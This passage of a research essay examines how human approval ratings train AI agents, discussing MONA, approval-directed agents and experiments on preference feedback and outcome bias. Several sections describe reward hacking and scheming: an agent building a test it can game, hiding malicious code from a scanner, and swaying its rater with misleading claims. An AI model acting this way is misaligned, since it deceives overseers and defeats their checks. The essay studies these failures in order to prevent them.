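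Cushman's account of learning strengthens this objection. Suppose someone assigns a value of 1.3 to an action, which then brings a reward of 2.0. The person moves the value part of the way toward the reward, perhaps to 1.5. With enough repetitions, the value settles near the average reward. An action that leads to another valuable action also gains value, and so on back to the start of the sequence. In reinforcement learning, this is a standard way to estimate a Q-value. So a habit learned this way contains an estimate of future reward, even if the person doesn't know where the estimate came from.

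*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) provides direct evidence that results affect how much people rely on rules. In its four experiments, 2,328 people faced 13 dilemmas between following a moral rule and breaking it for a greater benefit, and saw what happened after each choice. In one group, breaking the rule always turned out well, and the share of people who chose to break it rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. In the other group, following the rule always turned out well, and the share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%.

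These people seem to have changed their forecasts more than their habits. In the second experiment, those who had seen rule-following succeed thought it more likely to succeed in new dilemmas, but their emotional reactions to harmless versions of harmful acts didn't change significantly. This supports Ngo's view even more than the stored-forecast objection does, because it suggests that people follow a rule partly because they expect it to turn out well this time.

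However, results affected what people chose to do more than how morally right they rated an action, and in the second experiment the effect on ratings wasn't significant. Rating a step is more like judging whether an action is right than choosing one. Thirteen dilemmas are also too few to show how people form a habit over years.

In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) designed a task to distinguish stored values from forecasts. In each of 125 rounds, 130 participants chose whether to send a runaway wagon toward a worker on a closed track or toward a city's reservoir. An unreliable computer sent it the opposite way 30% of the time. Suppose this happens and nobody gets hurt. A participant who attaches value to the choice itself will be more likely to repeat it because a good result followed, while one who thinks about causes will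 be less likely to repeat it because the good result came from the other track.

When the wagon went where they sent it, participants repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good result and 87.0% after a bad one. After a computer error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%, as one would expect if the two kinds of learning cancelled out. The researchers conclude that people use both, though the differences are small. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) found that people depend more on stored values when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harming themselves.

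The best reply to the objection is that a stored value doesn't depend on what this particular step will cause. Cushman accepts that past outcomes create the value, but points out that the value doesn't refer to any particular outcome. The rat in the lever experiment learned to press because of food, but its pressing didn't depend on expecting to enjoy food now.

Suppose a supervisor has found that 80% of studies with a comparison group gave useful answers, but only 20% of studies without one did. The research agent now proposes a small pilot only to find out whether the four colleges can recruit enough learners, a question that doesn't require a comparison group. A supervisor who went by habit would give the pilot 0.2, whereas one who forecast its result might give it 0.8.

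The reply shows that a rating can come from experience without being a forecast of where this step leads, but not that the rating measures soundness. The recruitment pilot was sound but was still marked down out of habit, because that habit reflects how studies of its kind have usually turned out.

The reply works better for deductions. A student may learn from getting good marks that you can multiply both sides of an equation by the same number, but that rule has a proof, and it would still be valid if every student who used it had failed the exam. So how the rater learned the rule doesn't affect what the rater is checking.

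Many other rules fall between a proof and a habit. Cheung and colleagues analysed how 380 people said they had made moral decisions. Those who said they relied more on rules tended to say they relied less on intuition, which suggests that people often apply rules deliberately. Rules also don't have to come from a record of good results. *Resource-rational contractualism* suggests that moral rules are shortcuts to arrangements that people would agree on for their mutual benefit. A rule about getting learners' consent could well have started that way, and a rater can check whether a step follows it whatever its origin.

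Rating by habit or rule would also avoid the problem in Ngo's example of the novel. A supervisor who only asks whether the opening paragraph is well written doesn't imagine the propaganda later in the book, so the propaganda can't persuade them.

But this doesn't answer Ngo's point about training very capable agents. Shah agreed that people turn to forecasts when something is new, and a very capable agent will probably propose many new things. Even top Go players couldn't judge AlphaGo's 37th move by habit. People who rely on habit can also miss harm in an unfamiliar form. Cushman and colleagues suggest that signing a torture order may not provoke the aversion that hitting someone does, because it doesn't look or feel like violence. AI agents do much of their work by writing text and running commands, so a rater may not sense that a step is harmful until they work out what it will do.

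## The view that forecasting is acceptable if real results never reach the rating

Shah had another answer to Ngo, which works even if raters only forecast. Nobody can wait a hundred years to find out whether an action was good, so someone has to predict where it leads. In ordinary training the agent makes that prediction, and Shah doesn't trust it to choose actions by what people consider good. He would have a person make the prediction instead, perhaps with the agent's help. On this view it is acceptable for a rating to be a forecast, as long as a person makes it and later events never change it.

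### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back at least to 2014, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimated rating. In chess, Arthur would play the move that Hugh thinks is best, even if a different move is better.

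Christiano wants Hugh to forecast, giving a higher rating to the action he expects to have better consequences. Hugh also has to forecast how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for the bridge and 0.01 for a detour, so it drives across. Hugh could prevent this by rating the detour, say, 0.995 whether or not the bridge will hold, since the detour takes only a little longer.

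Arthur's decisions can only be as good as the weaker of the two judges, since an action has to look good to both. Christiano plans to start with a simple agent and a human overseer and improve them together. In return for this limit, he expects mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur will behave half-heartedly and people will soon notice. By contrast, an agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem.

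Christiano was describing how an agent makes decisions, whereas MONA is a way of training one. Shah says the idea behind MONA came from Christiano and Uesato, and that Byrnes was describing the same idea. But training an agent on approval doesn't guarantee that it will make decisions by thinking about approval. Shah agreed with Ngo that an agent trained myopically may still think far ahead. The case for MONA therefore depends much more on what training rewards than on how the agent ends up thinking.

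### Two sources of foresight

MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent in situation s toward the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next situation s′, and E means an average over what might happen. MONA removes the expected later reward and adds a rating, so the agent maximises

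r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. In practice a single score may cover both terms.

Both formulas take the future into account. In ordinary training, information about the future comes from rewards the agent collects later, which Farquhar and colleagues call "foresight-via-optimization". In MONA, it comes from the person who sets the reward, which they call "foresight-via-reward". They think that most of the power of reinforcement learning normally comes from optimization, but that foresight in the reward is much easier to understand and control.

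Suppose the research agent studying adult literacy can either use a standard reading test for its pilot or write its own. If it writes its own, it can later drill the learners on the exact words in the test, and the results will look excellent. The choice of test brings no immediate reward, and the final reward depends on the measured improvement. The agent can expect 6 points with the standard test and 9 with its own, so ordinary training favours writing its own.

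Under MONA, a supervisor rates the choice when the agent makes it. This supervisor hasn't thought of the trick. They give the standard test 6 and the agent's test 5 because nobody has checked how well the agent's test measures reading, so the agent learns to use the standard test. The supervisor doesn't have to detect the cheating, because they have no reason to prefer the step that would make it possible.

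A more accurate forecast could have made things worse. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the later reward the best possible agent would collect, MONA produces an agent that is optimal for the original reward. They conclude that the method can work for any task, given good enough approval. But if the original reward has a loophole, the optimal agent uses it. A supervisor who correctly predicted 9 points for the agent's own test, and based the rating on that prediction, would teach the agent to cheat. MONA's protection against cheating depends on the supervisor forecasting whether the work will be good, not just what score it will get.

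Since approval can't depend on observed consequences, it can't come from automatic step labels like those Zhang and colleagues tested. Shah would still show the supervisor the immediate result in some cases, such as which page a click opened when an agent is using a computer. This seems safe and would prevent some silly mistakes.

Companies already train chatbots in a similar way, by having people rate single replies and favouring replies with higher ratings. The MONA paper considers this close to its own method. MONA can also combine approval with limited ordinary optimization, in which the agent considers rewards over the next few steps and approval stands in for all later rewards. Looking further ahead usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunity for reward hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues construct an exception in which an agent that considers one step earns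 91 points in total and an agent that considers two steps loses 91.

### What the agent has reason to control

The main theoretical result is about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. A diagram with arrows from causes to effects shows where these incentives exist. The agent has an incentive to control an event if a path leads from its action, through that event, to a reward used in training.

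In ordinary training every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all the situations and rewards that follow its action. In MONA only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the situation that directly produces them, but nothing later. When it chooses a reading test, for example, it gains nothing by making a later result easier to fake.

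The agent does have an incentive to control the approval. Farquhar and colleagues say this includes making a human rater think the action will lead to desirable results. The literacy agent could claim that its own test is better suited to adults. If the supervisor believes this and raises the approval from 5 to 7, training will reinforce both the choice and the claim. So the agent can still distort the forecast when real results are kept out of the rating, but only through its current action.

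The researchers count this as single-step reward hacking and leave it to other methods, such as AI assistance for the people evaluating the work. They think it is usually the easier problem, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation. Trainers can also choose the size of a step. The researchers recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than the agent would need to cause serious harm with a single action. They accept that this limit may be severe for a strongly superhuman agent.

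The theorem also assumes that no arrow leads from later events back to the approval. Supervisors give Ngo's semi-myopic ratings after seeing the results, which adds such an arrow and brings back the incentive.

Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The first step of a long reward hack may happen to look best to the rater. An agent may also have picked up goals elsewhere in its training and take an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. The researchers consider this a reasonable concern and say it comes largely from discussions such as Ngo's essay. They think an agent is much less likely to stumble on a dangerous long-term hack than to find one through training that searches for it.

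### Six ways to produce an approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide how much approval an action gets, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies each one to the choice of reading test.

| How the supervisor decides | In the pilot study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves | Ask whether this test would help them run the study | Rewards only steps that the supervisor could make use of |
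| Predict how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Ask whether this test would help the agent run it | Still misses benefits that the supervisor can't foresee |
| Ask a more powerful predictor | Let traders bet on the study's score | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning the cheating |
| Finish the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | Run the study with the agent's test | The agent may steer the supervisor into completing a hack |
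| Let the agent finish in a simulator | Let it teach simulated learners | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| Let the agent finish in reality and calculate the reward as ordinary training would | Wait six months for the results | No protection remains |

The two safest methods are explicitly forecasts. The researchers say that in their main experiments, the approval was a prediction of how useful an action would be if the agent carried on.

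That description somewhat overstates the role of forecasting. In one of those experiments, an agent wrote tests for a computer program, and a language model rated them. The model was instructed to judge only whether each test was sound, meaning valid and correct. The researchers counted the rating as approval because good tests contribute to the final goal only indirectly. They also suggest having AI raters pick out steps that show good reasoning habits. So MONA allows ratings to be forecasts but doesn't require them to be, and someone who rejected Ngo's account of what raters do could still use MONA.

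Options further down the list are less safe, partly because they depend less on the supervisor's own understanding. When supervisors make the prediction themselves, they approve an action only if they can see why it would help. If they rely on a market or a research team, the action has to make sense only to the predictor, which may not report a problem it knows about. The paper includes prediction markets among the acceptable ways to produce approval, but warns about them in this list. Three months after publishing it, the researchers were stricter, saying the human should not use a highly accurate predictor, such as a prediction market, and then rate the predicted outcome.

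The other reason is that the agent gains influence over the result that determines its rating. If the supervisor finishes the study, the agent can benefit only from hacks the supervisor might carry out by accident. For example, it could choose test words that also appear in the supervisor's favourite textbook. If the agent finishes the study in a simulator, it can cheat deliberately, but only in ways the simulator reproduces. If it finishes the real study, it can also cheat in ways the simulator left out.

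The researchers expect methods that depend more on outcomes to earn higher measured rewards but be less safe. They left others to compare the six methods in a realistic setting, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) has begun comparing them in their block-pushing grid world.

### Small errors in approval and in reward

Shah's main argument for rating actions in advance is that a small error in a reward function can give an agent reason to cause a catastrophe, while a small error in approval probably won't. Most simple rewards favour gaining power, because power helps with almost any goal. An agent that wants as many berries as possible would benefit from controlling more land and stopping anyone from switching it off. An agent that seeks approval has reason to do these things only if the person rating its actions favours them.

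One reason for the difference is that errors in a reward can add up. Suppose a berry-collecting agent gets 1 point for each berry a sensor counts, but also gets 0.05 points by mistake each time it taps the sensor. In 1,000 steps it can collect 20 berries for 20 points or tap the sensor 1,000 times for 50, so ordinary training favours tapping. Now suppose a supervisor rates each action and makes an error of the same size, giving a useless tap 0.05. If the supervisor gives a step toward the next bush 0.5, the agent will keep walking. The number of taps it could make later doesn't matter, because approval for those taps never counts toward the current action. An error affects the agent's choice only if it is big enough to change which single action looks best.

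Shah gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles instead of finishing the race. A person approving each action wouldn't have approved of that. Shah accepts that a person giving the rewards by hand would probably have prevented it too. In that case, Shah would argue instead that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

Even a mistaken approval may be easy to recover from. In a discussion of MONA, Shah imagines an agent booking a table at a restaurant. The supervisor isn't paying attention and approves a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". At the next step, the supervisor can see that the page is wrong and approve going back. The agent may be somewhat inefficient, but it can still book the table.

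Ngo replies to this argument with the berry-collecting example, in which a supervisor who wants more berries also approves of gaining power. Ngo accepts that most possible approval functions wouldn't encourage an agent to seek power, but thinks this is because they contain no guidance on how to achieve anything difficult.

Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove of an attempted takeover. Ngo answered that a reward could penalise one too. Ngo also doubted that people are better at giving approval when an agent has to invent new strategies, since they don't know how valuable its individual actions are.

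Another participant supported Shah, arguing that a dangerous plan could score highest only if many separate approvals all favoured it, which seemed less likely than one badly defined reward favouring it. Ngo answered that the approvals aren't really separate, because the supervisor asks the same question about every action.

I think the argument depends on what kind of error one has in mind.

A mistaken belief affects many ratings in the same direction, whereas a careless slip, like approving the wrong click, affects one rating and the next can correct it. A supervisor who thinks only about berries might approve a fence, then more land, then a lock on the off switch, each for the same reason. But a person who can see how each step produces berries still has to approve it, while an automatic reward could reinforce all of them with nobody watching.

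Ngo replies that trainers can watch an agent under ordinary training too. Ngo allows that myopic training might be useful for forcing them to watch, but doubts that anyone would accept its drawbacks. This reply also depends on the supervisor noticing the bad behaviour, and Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for cases where the supervisor doesn't. In their example, an agent told to make money on a computer discovers that it can send malicious emails. A scanner catches the malicious code, and if ordinary training penalises the agent each time, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no extra reward unless the supervisor thinks it is useful, even if nobody has considered that the agent might use it to hide something.

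The best reason to think that forecasting in advance differs from rewarding results is that a supervisor has to recognise a trick to penalise it, but can withhold approval simply because they see no point in a step. This advantage disappears if the supervisor's forecast is accurate enough to predict the trick's effect on the score without identifying the cause, as happens with the prediction market.

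### What the method gives up

An agent rewarded only for what its supervisor can foresee gets no credit for good ideas whose benefits the supervisor can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will, almost by definition, achieve less measured reward than ordinary training, and that it would probably miss a move like AlphaGo's 37th. They think the agent could still exceed human ability by working much faster than people, or by thinking of a new strategy and explaining why it would work.

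They also point out that the move was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. A program that wins has done what its designers wanted, however strange its moves. When a reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the error, and people may not be able to tell which. Giving up such strategies therefore makes more sense for an agent running a company than for one playing Go.

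The researchers thought that, for the systems of early 2025, MONA's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and it was probably unnecessary. They advised developers to improve their monitoring for reward hacking first, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They warned that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour it can't detect survives.

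Shah gave a similar reason in January 2025, saying that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet, let alone the multi-step kind. That claim soon became harder to maintain. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, cites the independent evaluator METR's finding that reward hacking became increasingly evident in early and mid-2025. It also reports a reward hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt added a request not to reward hack, and 95% when the prompt asked only for methods that the task's designer likely intended.

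These figures undermine the claim that serious reward hacking is rare, but they don't show that developers should use MONA. They combine hacks that need several steps with single-step hacks, which MONA does nothing to prevent. In an interview published in June 2026, Shah still expected training to teach models to grab short-term reward rather than give them the ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power, partly because developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most. That limit may not last as agents take on longer tasks.

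## Whether people rate behaviour by where it leads: experiments on feedback to learning agents

Shah and Ngo disagreed about whether people can rate an action without estimating its consequences. The experiments closest to this question ask people to judge fragments of behaviour that stop before the task is finished. If people's judgments depend only on what happens within the fragment, they aren't forecasting, but they may be if their judgments also depend on where the fragment leaves the agent.

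### Two ways to score a fragment

Developers often train agents on people's choices between two short clips of behaviour. To turn the choices into a reward, they need a model of how people choose. The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people go by regret instead. Regret is the amount of expected reward the agent gave up compared with acting as well as possible. If nothing is left to chance, it is

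regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the reward the agent could still collect by acting as well as possible from that point on.

Their example is two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, a car that was safe heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The rewards in the table are invented, with -50 for a crash and -1 for a scrape.

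| | Car about to crash | Car that escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| V(end) | −50 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 50) = 50 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

Someone judging by partial return would prefer the car about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet, while someone judging by regret would prefer the scraped car, because its driver did as well as anyone could have. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will also prefer the scraped car.

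### The delivery van experiment

To test this, Knox and colleagues recruited people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them how a delivery van earned and lost money on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface. Some squares had a coin, which earned a dollar, or a roadblock, which cost a dollar. Participants drove the van themselves on several practice maps and then twice on the map used in the experiment.

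Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, leaving 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They had collected some of the pairs only to help the partial return model, which had done very poorly without them.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted people's choices by its loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the clips people chose. Giving each clip a 50% chance produces a loss of 0.69. The loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, roughly equivalent to giving the chosen clip a probability of 54% and 57% respectively. Regret was therefore the better model, but it still predicted individual choices poorly. This may be partly because the researchers had deliberately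 made the best route hard to work out from most squares.

Stronger evidence against partial return is that, among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation had improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. A later experiment, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), also found that the change in the situation's value affected people's preferences, whichever question the researchers asked.

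These people were unusually well placed to forecast because they knew the rules and the value of every outcome, and had driven on the same map. Someone rating a proposed six-month pilot study has none of these advantages, and might often want to answer "can't tell".

### Good driving or good prospects

The regret model fits these choices better, but this doesn't show that people forecast anything. Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination on ordinary road, where each move before the last costs 1 dollar. The value of that position is 50 − 9 = 41. The van moves one square away and then one square back.

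We can calculate the regret from the start and the end alone. The trip cost 2 dollars and the van is back where its value is 41, so the regret is 41 − (−2 + 41) = 2. We can also add up the regret of each move. The move away cost 1 dollar and lowered the van's value by another dollar, so its regret is 2. The move back was the best one available, so its regret is 0, and the total is again 2.

Someone who forecasts how the delivery will turn out can therefore give the same answer as someone who recognises doubling back as bad driving without imagining the rest of the trip. In a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) say that regret can account for preferences about both outcomes and decisions. This flexibility is useful for modelling people's choices, but it makes regret a poor way to test how people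 make them.

Regret is also defined by expected future reward, so it measures whether a step is sound only when sound steps have better prospects than unsound ones. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the false rule about prime factors has zero regret because it is as likely as correct factoring to give the right answer. Multiplying through by x is valid but has a regret of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65.

The delivery task had no steps like these. Participants saw the van's moves but not the reasoning behind them, so they couldn't see a good move made for a bad reason. Every move was also allowed, and the good moves were the ones that led to good results. The data rule out the idea that people considered only the reward within the clip, but they can't show whether people were predicting results or judging good practice.

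Adding chance would help separate ratings of decisions from ratings of results. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is the better decision.

| What the rater sees | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gamble that wins | 11 | 0 |
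| Gamble that loses | −10 | 0 |

Someone who judged by regret would prefer even the losing gamble to the safe option, because the decision was right and the result was bad luck, while someone who judged by results would rank the losing gamble last. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented. Their delivery task involved no luck, so it couldn't show which way the participants judged.

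### When developers mistake ratings for rewards

Developers who assume that people judge by partial return fit a number to each step so that the totals explain people's choices, and they take this number to be the step's reward. In their later paper, Knox and colleagues show that if people judge by regret, the number is instead an estimate of the step's optimal advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one.

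Mistaking advantages for rewards would be harmless if the estimates were perfect. An agent that made this mistake and looked ahead would find that the most it could collect later was always 0, so it would choose the same actions as an agent that took the action with the highest advantage each time.

Real estimates contain errors, and choices between clips of equal length don't determine where zero is on the scale. For example, adding 0.1 to every step's score raises both clips' totals equally and leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, but the best move in each situation now earns 0.1 instead of 0. If the van can go back and forth between two squares for a total score above 0, it can collect more reward by doing that forever than by making the delivery. If every loop has a total below 0, the agent will instead finish as soon as it can, even in a task where it ought to keep going.

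Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated training runs. Treating the estimates as rewards changed performance in 75 of them, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt. They could reduce such errors by including clips that continued after the task had ended, where every further step is worth 0. A program that followed the regret model generated all the preferences, so these runs provide no further evidence about how people choose.

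The same paper reinterprets how companies train chatbots. Developers have people compare single replies, then train the model as if each reply were a separate task, even though the conversation may continue. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the ratings measure only immediate reward. But if raters judge by regret, they already take the rest of the conversation into account, and the developers are right not to add later rewards.

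If this reading is right, chatbot developers may have been giving predicted-outcome rewards without intending to. The reading would also support Farquhar and colleagues' view that this kind of training is close to MONA. But it depends on Knox and colleagues' assumption that a model which fits choices about a delivery van also fits choices about replies. A rater who prefers one reply to another may not be thinking about the rest of the conversation.

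### When the rater's forecast is wrong

The regret model also assumes that people know what the best action is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking a single step toward the left edge of a grid, and the other shows two steps along a different route. A person who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the clip with the single step. An algorithm that knows the map and assumes the person does too will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

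Marklund and Van Roy propose that people add the reward within the clip to their own forecast of what will follow, whether or not that forecast is right. They call this total the bootstrapped return. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm using this model can learn what a person wants even from choices based on mistaken beliefs. For example, it could learn that a chess player likes capturing the queen only because it should help them win. *SP3O* (2026), a newer method, similarly assumes that people watching a clip can extrapolate what comes next.

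This model comes closer than the regret model to the idea that raters only forecast results, because it ignores where the clip started. Suppose one van starts close to its destination and drives two squares away from it. Another starts far away and drives two squares towards its destination, but still ends farther away than the first van. If the roads cost the same, someone who forecast the final result would prefer the first van, while someone who judged the driving would prefer the second.

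The correlation in the delivery experiment doesn't settle which of these things people did. It concerned the change in the van's situation from start to end, and a preference for clips that ended well could also produce such a correlation. Marklund and Van Roy support their model with proofs and simulations, not data on human choices. But they point out that when Christiano and other researchers trained agents on human preferences in 2017, the learned rewards reflected anticipated rewards, which suggests that people had considered what would happen after the clips ended.

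### The same step from three different dogs

A forecast of where a step leads also depends on who takes the later steps. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes two versions of the idea that feedback reflects the results people expect. In one, people rate an action as if ideal behaviour would follow, so the rating doesn't depend on how the agent currently behaves. In the other, they compare the action with what the agent usually does.

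MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback depends on the agent's usual behaviour. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Some participants heard that their dog was already good at this, others that it was alright or bad. A good dog took the shortest permitted route, an alright dog took a detour, and a bad dog walked straight through the green squares.

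After each move, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 (punishments such as a mild electric shock) to 50 (rewards such as treats). The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step from the same place.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such ratings follow an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it is than the agent's current behaviour. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shortest route is worth 10 points, the detour 6 and the walk through the green squares 2. The proposal predicts that people will rate the detour positively if the agent has been walking through the green squares, but negatively if it has been taking the shortest route.

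| Dog's earlier behaviour | Predicted advantage of the detour | Average rating of its first step |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 − 2 = 4 | 9.8 |
| Alright | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The difference between the bad dog and each of the others was statistically significant, but the difference between the alright dog and the good dog wasn't. The proposal doesn't explain why the alright dog's rating was so far below zero, since the dog was only repeating its earlier behaviour. Participants may have been comparing it with the shortest route, or losing patience because their training seemed to have no effect.

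Someone who rated only the step's soundness would have given all three dogs the same rating. A simple forecast of the result doesn't explain the ratings either. If the dog's record affected the forecast, people should have expected the good dog to do better from then on, yet they rated its step lower than the bad dog's. They seem to have been encouraging progress, which makes sense when training a dog. But this would be a problem for a developer who wanted each rating to describe the step itself, because the same step could be rated lower as the agent improved.

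### Praise as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and two other researchers contrast two things people might be trying to do when they give such feedback. They might give rewards for the learner to collect, or use rewards to tell the learner which actions are right.

Feedback can have very different effects depending on whether the learner treats it as a message about what to do or as a reward to collect. Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk along a path to a house and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. The dog will learn the route if it takes the biscuits as a message, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will keep going back to walk the same stretch again. The owner has created a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the learner to where it started with more reward than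 punishment.

Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid, with a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner. The other four squares were garden. In one experiment, 39 people rated 24 single steps, each by a different virtual dog. The ratings from 36 of the people created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps whose ratings add up to more than zero. One such loop ran along the path and back through the garden. Each step could be rated from −1 to 1, and the loop's six steps totalled 1.20 on average.

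Most participants followed one of two patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. The second group resembles a trainer who gives full marks for multiplying an equation by x, which is allowed but makes no progress. But they may have been judging steps by a lenient forecast of the result, since a dog that goes back one square can still reach the house.

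In two further experiments, participants trained one dog that gradually learned the route. They gave smaller rewards as it improved, which fits MacGlashan and colleagues' proposal. If participants had only been comparing each step with the dog's current behaviour, the rewards would have fallen to zero, but participants still gave correct steps along the path a reward of about 0.4 after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days of the game.

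The strongest evidence against the idea that people rate steps by the results they expect comes from three experiments where the learners responded to the feedback. In each, 180 participants taught a virtual dog or, in one case, a virtual child to follow a path to a goal. Some learners treated feedback as a message about which action was right, and people easily taught them the whole route. Other learners tried to collect as much reward as possible. People taught them to stay on the path but often couldn't get them to finish, because these learners kept walking back and forth for more praise. A simulated teacher that gave a large reward only for reaching the goal by the path, and punished mistakes, could teach every kind of learner.

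Participants could see when a learner was exploiting their praise for the steps along the way, but Ho and colleagues found no sign that they reduced it. A person who forecast what this learner would do next should have realised that another step forward would probably lead to another step back. Rewarding the step anyway makes more sense as a way of telling the learner that the step was right. The participants could still have been forecasting what would happen if the learner behaved ideally afterwards, so the result counts only against the idea that they were forecasting what it would actually do.

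It also gives a reason to use myopic training that doesn't depend on manipulation. If people mean their ratings as messages, an agent that tries to maximise the sum of those ratings has a reason to go round in circles. Ho and colleagues note that learning algorithms can avoid such loops by prioritising immediate rewards, but say that this prevents useful generalisation to future actions.

Ho and colleagues told participants to keep the dog on the path and out of the garden, so participants could easily judge each step by comparing it with a route they already knew, without predicting where it would lead. The supervisor of the literacy study has no such route, and may have to imagine where a pilot would lead before deciding whether it is the right next step.

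## How knowing the result changes judgments of a decision

A supervisor who rates the literacy pilot before it starts can't be influenced by how it turns out. Psychologists have mostly studied people who judge a decision after learning its result, but their experiments still bear on step ratings. If learning of a bad result lowers people's ratings by making the result seem to have been likely all along, those ratings must depend partly on how likely they think the result was. People who rate a step without knowing its result may also be relying on a forecast.

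### Two ways a result can change a rating

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was once you know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes how participants read scenarios and gave probabilities for different results. Some knew which result had occurred and had to say what probability people who didn't know would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave.

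Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result even though nobody could have known the result at the time. Hindsight bias can add to this effect, because a bad result can make the decision look riskier, which lowers its rating. But a result can also affect the rating directly, even when the judge knows exactly how risky the decision was. Baron and Hershey tested for this direct effect.

One of their cases concerns a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If survivors live 15 more years on average, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it.

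Suppose he has the operation and dies. Someone with hindsight bias might now put the risk at 30%, which reduces the benefit to 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 years and makes the operation look barely worthwhile. Someone with only outcome bias accepts the 8% risk and the 13.8-year benefit, but still thinks worse of the decision because the man died.

### Surgery and gambles

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When a physician chose the bypass operation, the average rating was 0.85 if it succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The students rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

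Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

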